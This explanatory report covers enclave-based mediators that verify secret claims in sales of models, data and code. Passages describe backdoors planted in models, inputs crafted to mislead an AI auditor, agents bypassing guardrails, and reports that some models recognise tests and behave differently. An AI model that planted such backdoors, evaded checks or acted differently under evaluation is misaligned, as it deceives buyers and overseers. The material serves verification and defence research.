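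Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, prove a more demanding result. Their decision-maker cannot commit to a rule such as cancelling the sale. After conflicting reports, she must choose an action that is best for her given some belief about the facts, and that leaves both experts worse off than honesty would have, whatever they know. Atakan and colleagues call such an action a uniform punishment.

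In their example, the decision-maker initially thinks that a statement has a 45% chance of being true. Two experts with the same interests choose a test that will change this to either 30% or 60%, and only they see the result. Whichever result they see, they would prefer the action that she takes after the other one, so a single expert would lie. With two experts, if one lies, their reports conflict. She then assumes a 40% chance and chooses an action that the experts like less than the honest outcome, whichever result they saw. Atakan and colleagues prove that such an action always exists when the experts choose the test that would serve them best if they had to reveal its result. With other tests, such an action may not exist. The experts in the example would not honestly report the result of a test that settled the question.

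Unlike this decision-maker, an attested mediator can commit to cancelling the sale after a mismatch, just as it can commit to breaking off talks in a dispute. It can also collect both reports before revealing anything. This matters because perfectly informed experts can reveal the whole truth in equilibrium if they report simultaneously, but not if they report one after the other, according to a result by Krishna and Morgan that Atakan and colleagues recount.

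The method works best if both experts have the same information. If each engineer is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, two honest reports will conflict in 18% of cases, and the mediator will cancel those sales needlessly. If their information is unrelated, comparing their reports is useless.

Collusion is harder to deal with. The theorem of Atakan and colleagues only rules out gains for an expert who lies alone. If there was no licence and the engineers agree beforehand to claim one, each receives $10,000 instead of $4,000. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because a single honest report would cancel the sale and cost both their bonuses. The enclave hides each engineer's report from the other, but it can't stop them from talking the day before. A buyer who expects them to collude should ignore their reports.

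The mediator could instead choose experts with opposing interests, such as one of the engineers and a manager at the company that owns the data. The manager would want to report a missing licence, since his company could then demand payment. But a mismatch between the two reports deters lies only if both experts lose from it, and the manager might prefer to see the sale cancelled. In that case he could stop it by contradicting an honest engineer.

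### Why a crowd cannot vouch for a secret

UMA's voters discuss disputes on Discord and post links to support their arguments, but nobody can link to the seller's confidential accounts. Outside reporters can judge only what they can see, and if the mediator showed them the accounts, it would reveal the secret it was supposed to protect. Even asking hundreds of strangers whether a company earned $2 million last quarter could be harmful, because it tells them that somebody is negotiating with the company.

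Staking doesn't help voters who lack the evidence, because they still want to be in the majority and will vote for whatever answer seems most likely without it. If most companies of the seller's size earn less than $2 million, the safest vote is "No," regardless of what this seller earned. The dispute over Strategy's bitcoins arose because outsiders likewise had no confirmation of the sale until the company disclosed it.

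The mediator can ask reporters about a public fact that would probably be different if the secret claim were false. For example, suppose 80% of sellers with revenue of $2 million have ten customers who publicly name them as a supplier, but only 20% of sellers with less revenue do. If the buyer initially thinks a seller's claim to have $2 million in revenue has a 50% chance of being true, a report that the seller has ten such customers raises that chance to 80%.

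A seller who knows about this test can pay friendly companies to name it. If half of the low-revenue sellers without ten such customers did so, the same report would raise the chance to only 57%. The reporters would be right about what they saw, as with the price of MNGO. The test is useful only if faking the public consequence costs more than the seller would gain.

To check the claim that the seller has sold no other copy of the model, reporters could look for rival products that give the same unusual answers, but they would miss a copy that another buyer uses only internally.

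Some secrets become public later, for instance when a company files its annual accounts. In such cases, the mediator can postpone the question and hold back part of the payment until reporters can answer it.

**Admitting named experts.** The parties could instead let two accountants examine the seller's records through the enclave, which would release only their verdicts. Both would see the same documents, giving them the closely matched information that cross-verification requires. Unlike anonymous token holders, they would also have professional reputations to lose. But the enclave cannot erase the accountants' memories, so the parties would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

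Bribing two accountants is also easier than bribing 11 reporters. The mediator can make bribery harder by drawing the two at random from a longer list. If the seller had bribed five of 20 accountants before the draw, the chance that both accountants drawn were bribed would be about 5%. The mediator would have to keep the draw secret from the seller, but an accountant looking for a bribe could still reveal that he had been chosen.

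The seller's customers could also each tell the mediator privately what they paid, and the mediator could compare their answers with the seller's records. This would expose an invoice the seller had made up in a real customer's name, but not one that an accomplice was willing to confirm.

Accountants can likewise judge only the records they receive. If the seller forges a contract, two honest accountants may both accept it, and their agreement will show only that neither lied about the document. They could phone the customer to check, as auditors do, but the customer would learn that somebody was examining the seller's books.

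## Running a disclosed model or code inside the enclave

The mediator can check the seller's claim that a trained model is 94% accurate on the buyer's task by running the model, which accountants cannot do by examining the seller's books. The seller uploads the model to the enclave, the buyer uploads test cases with the correct answers, and the mediator counts how many the model gets right. Neither party sees the other's upload or has to trust a description of it. Similarly, the seller in the bargaining model of Stephenson and colleagues could not exaggerate because the buyer's agent examined the invention itself.

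How much such a check proves depends on the claim.

| Claim | Example | Check | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The seller knows the two prime factors of a given number | The mediator multiplies them | The claim may differ from what the buyer needs |
| Testable on samples | The model is 94% accurate on the buyer's task | The mediator runs the model on random cases | Luck, leaked cases, repeated attempts |
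| A matter of judgement | The code implements the method described in a paper | An AI model in the enclave reads the code | Mistakes by the AI model, text written to mislead it |

### Claims with an exact answer

Some secrets are hard to find but easy to check. If a seller claims to know two large primes that multiply to a given 600-digit number, the mediator can multiply them in a fraction of a second. A seller who has proved a theorem can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program can check every step. A seller who claims to control a cryptocurrency wallet can sign a nonce with the wallet's private key without showing the key even to the mediator. In all these cases, a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

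The buyer still has to read the claim carefully. A proof checker confirms the theorem exactly as the seller wrote it, and the seller may have defined a term in a way the buyer does not expect. A signature shows that the seller can use the key, but not that nobody else can.

Tramer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, proposed using enclaves to prove and sell knowledge. They designed their proofs for an enclave that leaks without limit, so an attacker can watch the whole computation but not alter it. A seller who checks a factorisation on its own machine loses nothing from such leaks, because the enclave holds only the seller's secret. Testing the trained model on the buyer's cases requires an enclave that keeps its data hidden from the seller, who could otherwise learn those cases.

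The mediator can also determine some facts about the trained model exactly, such as its number of parameters and whether it fits into 80 gigabytes of memory. If the sale includes code, the mediator can compile it and run the tests the parties agreed on.

### How much 1,000 test cases can show

The mediator can report exactly how many of 1,000 given cases the model gets right. But the buyer wants to use the model on cases not yet collected, and for those this result only gives an estimate of the model's accuracy.

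Suppose the model gets 940 cases right. If the buyer drew the cases at random from the kind it will face later, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96·√(p·(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.94 and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the real accuracy probably lies between 92.5% and 95.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

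| Test cases | Margin at a score of 94% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 4,000 | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points |

The parties have to allow for this margin when they choose a pass mark. If the mediator required 940 correct answers, a model with a real accuracy of exactly 94% would fail almost half the time. With a pass mark of 925, it would pass 98% of the time. A model with a real accuracy of 92% would pass 30% of the time, and one with 90% less than 1%.

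For rare but serious failures, the buyer can require the model to complete a test without any. Suppose a model that must not approve forged invoices rejects all 300 in a test. If it approved a share f of all forgeries, its chance of rejecting all 300 would be (1 − f)^300, which is 4.9% when f is 1%. The buyer can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. It takes 3,000 tests to show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, and three million to show that it is below one in a million. No number of tests on samples can show that the model never fails.

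The buyer's test set is itself a private input, and a buyer who wants a lower price may gain by corrupting it. If the buyer supplied wrong answers for 5% of the cases, a model with an accuracy of 94% would score only about 89%. The mediator can guard against this by running a public model on the same cases. If both sides know roughly how well the public model does on such tasks, and it scores far below that level, the test set is probably faulty.

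### Leaked cases and repeated attempts

A model that has memorised the answers to all 1,000 cases would score 100% and could be useless for anything else. Partial leaks are harder to notice. If the seller had trained the model on 400 of the cases and it had memorised those answers, a model with a real accuracy of 90% would score 94%.

Test cases often leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and co-authors, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and co-authors, who found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. For the Gemini pilot, Trask's team therefore took prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. Testing Gemini through its ordinary interface would have shown the prompts to Google.

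Repeated attempts can inflate a score even if no case leaks. According to Trask and colleagues, one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. Suppose the seller also has 27 versions, all with a real accuracy of 92%, and needs 940 correct answers out of 1,000. Each version has about a 1% chance of reaching 940 by luck. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is more than a one in five chance that at least one of them will.

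The same applies to tests without failures. A model with a failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh cases. To reduce this to 5%, the mediator would have to require about 525 tests without a failure in each attempt.

If the seller learns the exact score after each test, it can make small changes to the model and keep those that raise the score. This gradually fits the model to the hidden cases, even though the seller never sees them. The mediator should therefore release only "pass" or "fail".

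An enclave's memory disappears when it stops, so the mediator cannot reliably count test attempts. The buyer's agent can count them because it must supply the cases before any test can run. The seller can try any number of versions on its own data beforehand, as long as only one is run on the secret test cases.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a protocol for such tests and built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. The protocol involves a model provider, an auditor who owns the test, and users who later want to know that they are talking to the tested model. In the sale, the seller is the provider and the buyer is the auditor.

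1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the provider first sends it in encrypted form to a separate enclave, which quantises it. This means rounding the model's numbers to fewer bits so that it takes up less memory. The enclave publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions.
2. For the test, the provider and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The provider then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and data.
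3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area in which hostile code from either side cannot tamper with the rest of the enclave.
4. The test program outputs a single combined result. The enclave attests which model, test program and data produced it, and publishes the result and the attestation in a public log.
5. When a user wants to use the model, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the test result.

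The enclave has to sign the result together with the hashes, because otherwise whoever passes the result on could change it. The paper's text describes the attestation this way, but its pseudocode leaves the result out of the signed data, so an engineer who copied the pseudocode would have to add the result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), so the team quantised the model to four bits and ran it on the main processor (CPU). They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic language. For comparison, they also ran the same quantised model without an enclave and the full-precision model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

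| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their enclave prototype cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The prices they list support the first figure but not the second. By those prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU.

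Even so, a single test is cheap. If the buyer's 1,000 cases needed 100 tokens each, the test would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 on the prototype, or take eight minutes and cost 12 cents on the GPU.

With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the multiple-choice scores is more than four points, so the differences between the three runs of the quantised model may be due to chance. The full-precision model did better, but much of its lead came from the quantised model's failure to answer in the required form, since 57.4% of the quantised model's readable answers in the enclave were correct. If the buyer receives the full-precision model, the seller would not want the price to be based on the quantised version's accuracy.

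### Enclaves with graphics processors

GPU enclaves remove most of the overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version could reduce it to a factor of five. Later measurements, which compare the same GPU with and without the enclave, show much lower overhead than that.

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an Nvidia H100 lost 4–8% of its speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on a rented Google server, where tokens per second fell by 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17.5% for one with 30 billion. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower speed.

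Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential computing reduced performance by only 1–3% after careful configuration, but by 30–40% with unmodified software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but they also explain the cause of the slowdown. The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed, but the encrypted channel through which the CPU sends commands adds about 12 microseconds to each one.

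In a simplified benchmark, producing one token for each of eight requests took 181 commands, and encryption made this step take 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands, the step took only 4% longer than without encryption.

Their largest models ran on several GPUs at once, a setup that Schnabl and colleagues had described as unsupported a year earlier. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. They did not measure how long start-up and attestation took, which matters more for a test that lasts a few minutes than for a service that runs for months.

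At these rates, computing cost gives a buyer little reason to avoid an enclave. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review.

Code review is difficult because the seller may want to hide the program that runs the model as well as the model itself. The buyer then cannot check whether the program sends the test cases to the seller. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as a function that adds two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out. The two sides can also exchange mock versions of the model and the test beforehand to check that their programs work together.

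### Yes-or-no questions about private code

Many claims about code can't be checked with a simple pass-or-fail test. For example, a buyer may want to know whether a program implements the method in the seller's paper. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes letting an AI model in an enclave read the code and answer questions about it.

1. The seller's software hashes every file and sends the signed list of hashes to the auditor, the AI model in the enclave. After that, the seller can't change a file unnoticed.
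2. The seller limits the number of questions, for example to 40 per session, and the number of requests the auditor can make to the seller's computer for each question.
3. The buyer's own AI agent splits a broad question into narrow ones that have a true-or-false answer.
4. The auditor searches and reads the files on the seller's computer. It compares the hash of each file with the list and stops if one differs.
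5. A fixed filter lets only four answers through: true, false, unsure and error.
6. Both sides sign a running hash of everything that passes between them. The buyer gets a signed answer. The auditor also writes a report with its reasoning, but only the seller can decrypt it.

Each answer reveals at most two bits, so 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits, which is too few to copy a program or a 256-bit key. But a buyer could use the answers to narrow down a secret figure, as with the revenue threshold. The seller should therefore also approve the questions. Rowstron mentions this approval as a possible extension.

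Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science projects with code on GitHub, treating the code as private. He ran Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Google's servers and only emulated the enclave, so the experiment tested the auditor's judgement but not the secrecy. In real use, this setup would send parts of the seller's code to Google. An open model could run inside the enclave instead, but Rowstron considers small open models much less capable. The B200 results suggest that much larger open models could now run there with little overhead.

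The system took between 20 and 85 minutes to answer five questions about each project. Rowstron then repeated the experiment but gave the buyer's agent a paper about a different project. The code was the same, so only the answers to the first two questions should have changed.

| Question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with the wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
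| Is there good evidence that the paper's results come from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete, would it compile, and has someone tested it? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 of 21 changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 of 21 changed |
| Are all cryptographic functions correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 of 21 changed |

The auditor did well on the first two questions. Rowstron checked the five unexpected answers by hand, and they seemed correct. One project got a "no" on both questions, and a second AI tool later found that its source files were empty skeletons. But a paper about a different project is easy to recognise, and a dishonest seller would offer code that almost matches the description. In Rowstron's one example of this harder task, an audit of his own system, the auditor found that the code lacked the limits on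 questions that his draft described.

On the other three questions, 18 of 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron says that fewer than 20% changed, which is true only if the total includes the 42 answers to the first two questions. He attributes the changes to borderline cases, which is plausible for production quality because it is partly a matter of taste. But whether cryptographic functions are correct is a factual question, and it had the most changes.

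Rowstron did not check all the answers by hand, so there is no figure for the auditor's accuracy. He had Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool with full access to the code, review the first set of answers. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and objected to 11 of the other 63. In three of the 11, it gave the same answer but disputed the reasons. It also found that the auditor had reported insecure home-made cryptography in a project that used a standard library correctly. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because both use Google's models and may make the same mistakes.

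A mediator could ask the AI model each question several times and take the majority answer. This would reduce random variation but not the errors that the model makes every time. Some questions don't need the model's judgement. The auditor had to guess whether the code would compile, but a compiler could have determined this. As an extension, Rowstron suggests running the code in an enclave.

The seller does not need a new audit for every buyer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes audits in which an AI model in an enclave examines private code and ties its verdict to the code's hash. Whenever this code runs, the attestation includes the same hash, so anyone who receives the code's output can look up the verdict without seeing the code itself.

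### A plan that both sides sign

Rowstron's auditor decides which files to read and how to reach an answer. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) instead describes a system in which the two sides agree on every step beforehand. They write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the computation steps and the outputs. Each step is either ordinary code or an instruction to a named open AI model. The enclave runs only the signed plan, and both sides must sign any change.

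In the developers' example, an AI company wants to know how its customers use its chatbot. A customer uploads her conversations to the enclave, and the company may ask only what share of them is about work. The program first checks that the plan allows the company's question. The AI model then sorts the conversations, and the company receives the totals but none of the text. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* applies this kind of protocol to safety monitoring, so that customers can verify what an AI company is looking for in their conversations.

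The last step of a plan can be ordinary code that releases a single bit, such as "yes" or "no". Even if the AI model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it, no more than one bit leaves the enclave per run. This protects the secrets but does not ensure that the bit is correct.

The developers therefore added an appeals procedure, which gives a party two ways to respond if the AI model wrongly flags something.

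- It can make a minimal correction to the data, for example by fixing a typing error that misled the AI model. The enclave then repeats the check.
- It can propose a second question that clears up the misunderstanding, for example by showing that what looked like the name of a public figure is the name of an internal product.

Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under signed instructions, so neither side can use them to extract other information. The developers argue that the AI model can err on the side of raising too many alarms, because a wrongly accused party always has evidence to clear itself and a guilty one does not.

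This argument is too optimistic for a mediator that cannot verify its inputs. The evidence that clears an honest seller may be a licence agreement, which a dishonest seller can forge. Appeals also give a guilty party more attempts, one of which may succeed by luck. The developers propose a public log that records every appeal and whether it succeeded, which would make a long series of appeals easy to notice.

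Appeals do not help when the AI model misses a real problem, because the seller has no reason to appeal and the buyer can't see the data that would show the mistake.

The prototype runs in a real enclave, but its developers say it is not yet secure. Anyone can log in to the demonstration as both parties and see the data of each. Nobody has yet seriously tried to break its guarantees.

### Defences against misleading inputs

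A party can write its files or data so that they mislead the AI model that judges them. If the model is open, the party can practise on its own copy first. *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes two defences against this.

The plan lists several AI models, and the enclave picks one at random when it runs. Anyone trying to cheat then has to prepare an input that misleads all of them.

Each side supplies a **private filter**, a program that screens the other side's data for manipulation. Each side keeps its filter's workings secret so that the other can't practise getting manipulated data past it. The filter must not be able to change the data or send out more than a few bits, since its owner could otherwise use it to spy on the other side.

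Rowstron relies more on evidence. The seller has to commit to the contents of every file before the audit starts, so it cannot adapt them to the auditor's questions. The buyer can also ask whether the files contain signs of manipulation. If the manipulation still succeeds, the signed record commits the seller to the exact files it showed.

This deters a seller only if it expects someone to look at the record later. The seller keeps the files, and only the seller can decrypt the auditor's report, so a suspicious buyer would need a contract or court order to force the seller to disclose both.

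## What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the seller's model gets 940 of the buyer's 1,000 cases right, and the mediator reports a pass. This doesn't establish that the seller will deliver the file that was tested, that the model will do as well on new inputs, or, if the buyer is paying to be its only owner, that nobody else has a copy.

### Tying the result to one model

A dishonest seller could submit a good model for the test and deliver a cheaper one. If the buyer receives the model as a file, binding prevents this by tying the test result to one exact model or program, usually by its hash. The mediator reports the hash of the tested model along with the result, and the buyer compares it with the hash of the delivered file. The mediator can also hand over the tested file when the payment arrives.

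The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's answers. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme can give two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound. For example, a seller who wants to hide the model's architecture might propose hashing only the list of its numbers. Twelve numbers would then have the same hash whether they were arranged in three rows of four or four rows of three, although the two tables compute different things. Checking too early is also risky, because the software may still round or rearrange the numbers while loading them.

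Many buyers use a model only through an API, an interface that other programs can call, while the seller keeps the model file on a server. Binding then requires attested serving, in which an enclave runs the model and attests to its identity, as in the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues.

Newer designs attach a signed record to each answer. The system in *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run and signs that hash, the input and the output for every call, so nobody can swap the model between calls unnoticed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede each request, to the record. If the record omitted the prompt, an operator could leave the weights alone and instruct the model to give short answers that take little compute.

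A large model runs mostly on graphics processors, so the buyer has to check those too. Asad and Grunseid describe a check that combines a report from the main processor with one from the graphics processor, which releases its session keys only after the chain of attestations proves valid.

As with an attested data feed, the server should be in a data centre run by someone other than the seller, because a seller with physical access to it could forge the attestations.

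Attested serving slows a busy service only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured a loss of less than 3% on an H100 answering 64 requests at once.

But buyers of the best-known models cannot yet get this protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major vendors offered attested answers through its API. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves but do not use them to attest answers from their own AI services, and Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option. The paper estimates that vendors could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

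### Recognising a substitute by its answers

Without attested serving, a buyer can only study the model's answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints, each offering a named model, at three of the services. They used a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is answering but does not prove it.

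Subtler substitutions are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised versions, which are cheaper to run. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of the answers did better on larger models, but it failed when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantised version.

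Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word, gave a stronger signal, but a provider can stop releasing them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses ordinary requests and needs only the text of the answers. The main difficulty is that honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The test distinguishes the effects of these settings from substitution in four steps.

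1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and collects the answers.
2. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
3. The auditor looks for the single temperature at which the answers as a whole are about as surprising as they should be. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect.
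4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises the alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints they considered honest, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated providers that sent one request in ten to a substitute. The test caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. Two older tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught none in the main comparison when they were required to accept the same range of honest settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

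In all three weak results, the substitute was the previous version of the claimed model. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings.

| Model that answered one request in ten | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a cheaper design | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
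| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help with the last of these. Even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests, a test with 200 requests detected it only 7% of the time.

The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, which a buyer of API access normally doesn't have. A mediator could run the test without showing the buyer the weights. The seller would upload the tested model again, the mediator would confirm its hash, and the buyer would submit the answers it had collected.

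### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even the right model may contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. For example, a company that sells a model for detecting forged invoices could keep such a key and charge forgers for its use. It would tell them how to change the cents in the amount or abbreviate the address so that the model approves the invoice. A test on 300 randomly chosen forgeries, or even three million, would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

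*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can make some backdoors undetectable. The proofs cover classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and assume that the examiner lacks the backdoor key and has a realistic amount of computing time.

| What the examiner has | Models covered | Assumption | What the examiner cannot do |
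|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to any inputs it chooses | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist | Find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ |
| The complete model and its training data | Models trained with random Fourier features, an older and simpler method | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |
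| The complete model and its training data | Simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random units | Finding a certain faint pattern in random data is hard | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

Attestation also depends on secure signatures, so the assumption in the first row is hard to avoid. A mediator that only runs test cases therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, however many it runs.

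A mediator that holds the weights can also inspect them. The theory is less discouraging here, because the proofs in the other two rows cover only simple models and nobody has extended them to the large networks that companies sell today. Inspecting large networks may still fail, since researchers keep publishing new attacks and new defences, and neither side has a clear advantage.

In the two cases where inspection fails, the developer uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the buyer supply these numbers and demand proof that the developer trained the model correctly. An enclave could provide this proof by doing the training. This helps a buyer who only needs computing power and can specify the whole procedure, but it is less useful to one who is paying for the developer's expertise, because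 the developer then chooses the method and data.

The buyer could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and her co-authors show that a backdoor of the kind in the first row can survive this. Adding random noise to every input can neutralise a backdoor if the buyer knows how large the secret alterations are, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

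### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs, and uses the example of a program that is supposed to add and subtract but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs.

Suppose the buyer needs 3 + 4 and fears that the program gets exactly this sum wrong. The buyer picks a random number, say 10, and asks the program for three other results:

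- 3 + 10 = 13
- 4 − 10 = −6
- 13 + (−6) = 7

The random number cancels out, and the buyer gets the answer without ever asking for 3 + 4. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is wrong at most 45% of the time. If the buyer repeats the procedure with many different random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost certainly be right. (The paper uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that any number can serve as the random one.)

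The trick works because sums are related in a known way. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These conditions concern the task, so a malicious developer can't violate them by tampering with the model. But the methods cannot work for every task, and no known rule of this kind separates forged invoices from genuine ones. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to effective defences for real models.

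### Models that recognise a test

AI developers have also reported that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A buyer can make detection harder by taking test cases from its own past work and presenting them the same way it will present real work after the purchase. This leaves fewer clues that the cases are a test, but the buyer cannot show that none remain.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

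Users can also read more into an attestation than it shows. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system for developers to prove that their AI agent uses a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's actions or answers. The guardrail's code is public, but the agent remains secret.

1. An enclave loads the guardrail together with a program that controls everything going into and out of the agent. The measurement covers both.
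2. The developer loads the secret agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. The agent answers a user's request, and the guardrail checks the answer.
4. The enclave signs the measurement and a hash of the request and the answer, and the user compares these with the public code and the text received.

The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the agent's answer, and the user's check detected every change. The enclave made the agent and the guardrail about a third slower on average. The server cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

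Jin and colleagues warn that the result "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety." Both guardrails they tested made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, missed 46% of the unsafe messages. Loki, which checks facts by searching the web, recognised 81% of the false statements but only 61% of the true ones. Even when a guardrail made one of these mistakes, the user would receive a valid proof that it had run.

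A dishonest developer can also practise on a copy of the public guardrail until it finds misleading answers that pass. The agent could bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the measured program let it run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text that cannot run as a program. They also advise users to demand a guardrail that experts consider good, but most users would then depend on the experts' judgement.

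In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on a service outside the enclave, which the measured program called through an API. The attestation therefore shows that the program requested a check, but not which model performed it, so another model could have been substituted.

### The claim that no other copy was sold

A buyer may pay extra for a model that no competitor has, but a test of the model can't detect whether it has been copied. Hashes are little help in finding copies, since changing a single number in a copy changes its hash.

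The paper on Auditor-in-a-Box, the system in which both sides sign a plan for the enclave, distinguishes positive from negative commitments. A positive commitment shows that an agreed check ran on certain data. A negative commitment would show that the party is not doing the forbidden thing elsewhere. For instance, if an enclave checks an AI company's training for personal data, the company could still use such data in training that the enclave doesn't check.

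In the sale, the mediator could search the seller's contracts, invoices and download records for evidence of a second customer. If it found none, that result would cover those documents but not any contract the seller had left out.

The developers' remedy depends on an independent human evaluator, who would get access to a company's data and part of its code, decide which questions to ask and turn each into an automatic check. The enclave would run the checks and release very little information, perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator would return regularly to make sure the checks were still connected to the systems the company actually used.

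An accountant could do something similar for the buyer by finding out where the seller stores the model and setting up a weekly check of the download records. This would make a secret sale through the company's normal systems risky, but it would not reveal a copy an employee had taken home on a memory stick.

### Evidence that the seller does not submit

A commenter on the developers' proposal objected that parties could too easily tamper with data before submitting it, and suggested letting the enclave query the data centre itself. A seller would then have less opportunity to prepare a special set of records for the audit. But the seller's own software would still answer the queries and could return false records, so the mediator needs evidence from a source that the seller doesn't control.

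The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a design of this kind in 2026. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips under a treaty. The design does not depend on enclaves, because such states may not trust the companies that make them. The paper calls the owner of the data centre the prover and the other side the verifier.

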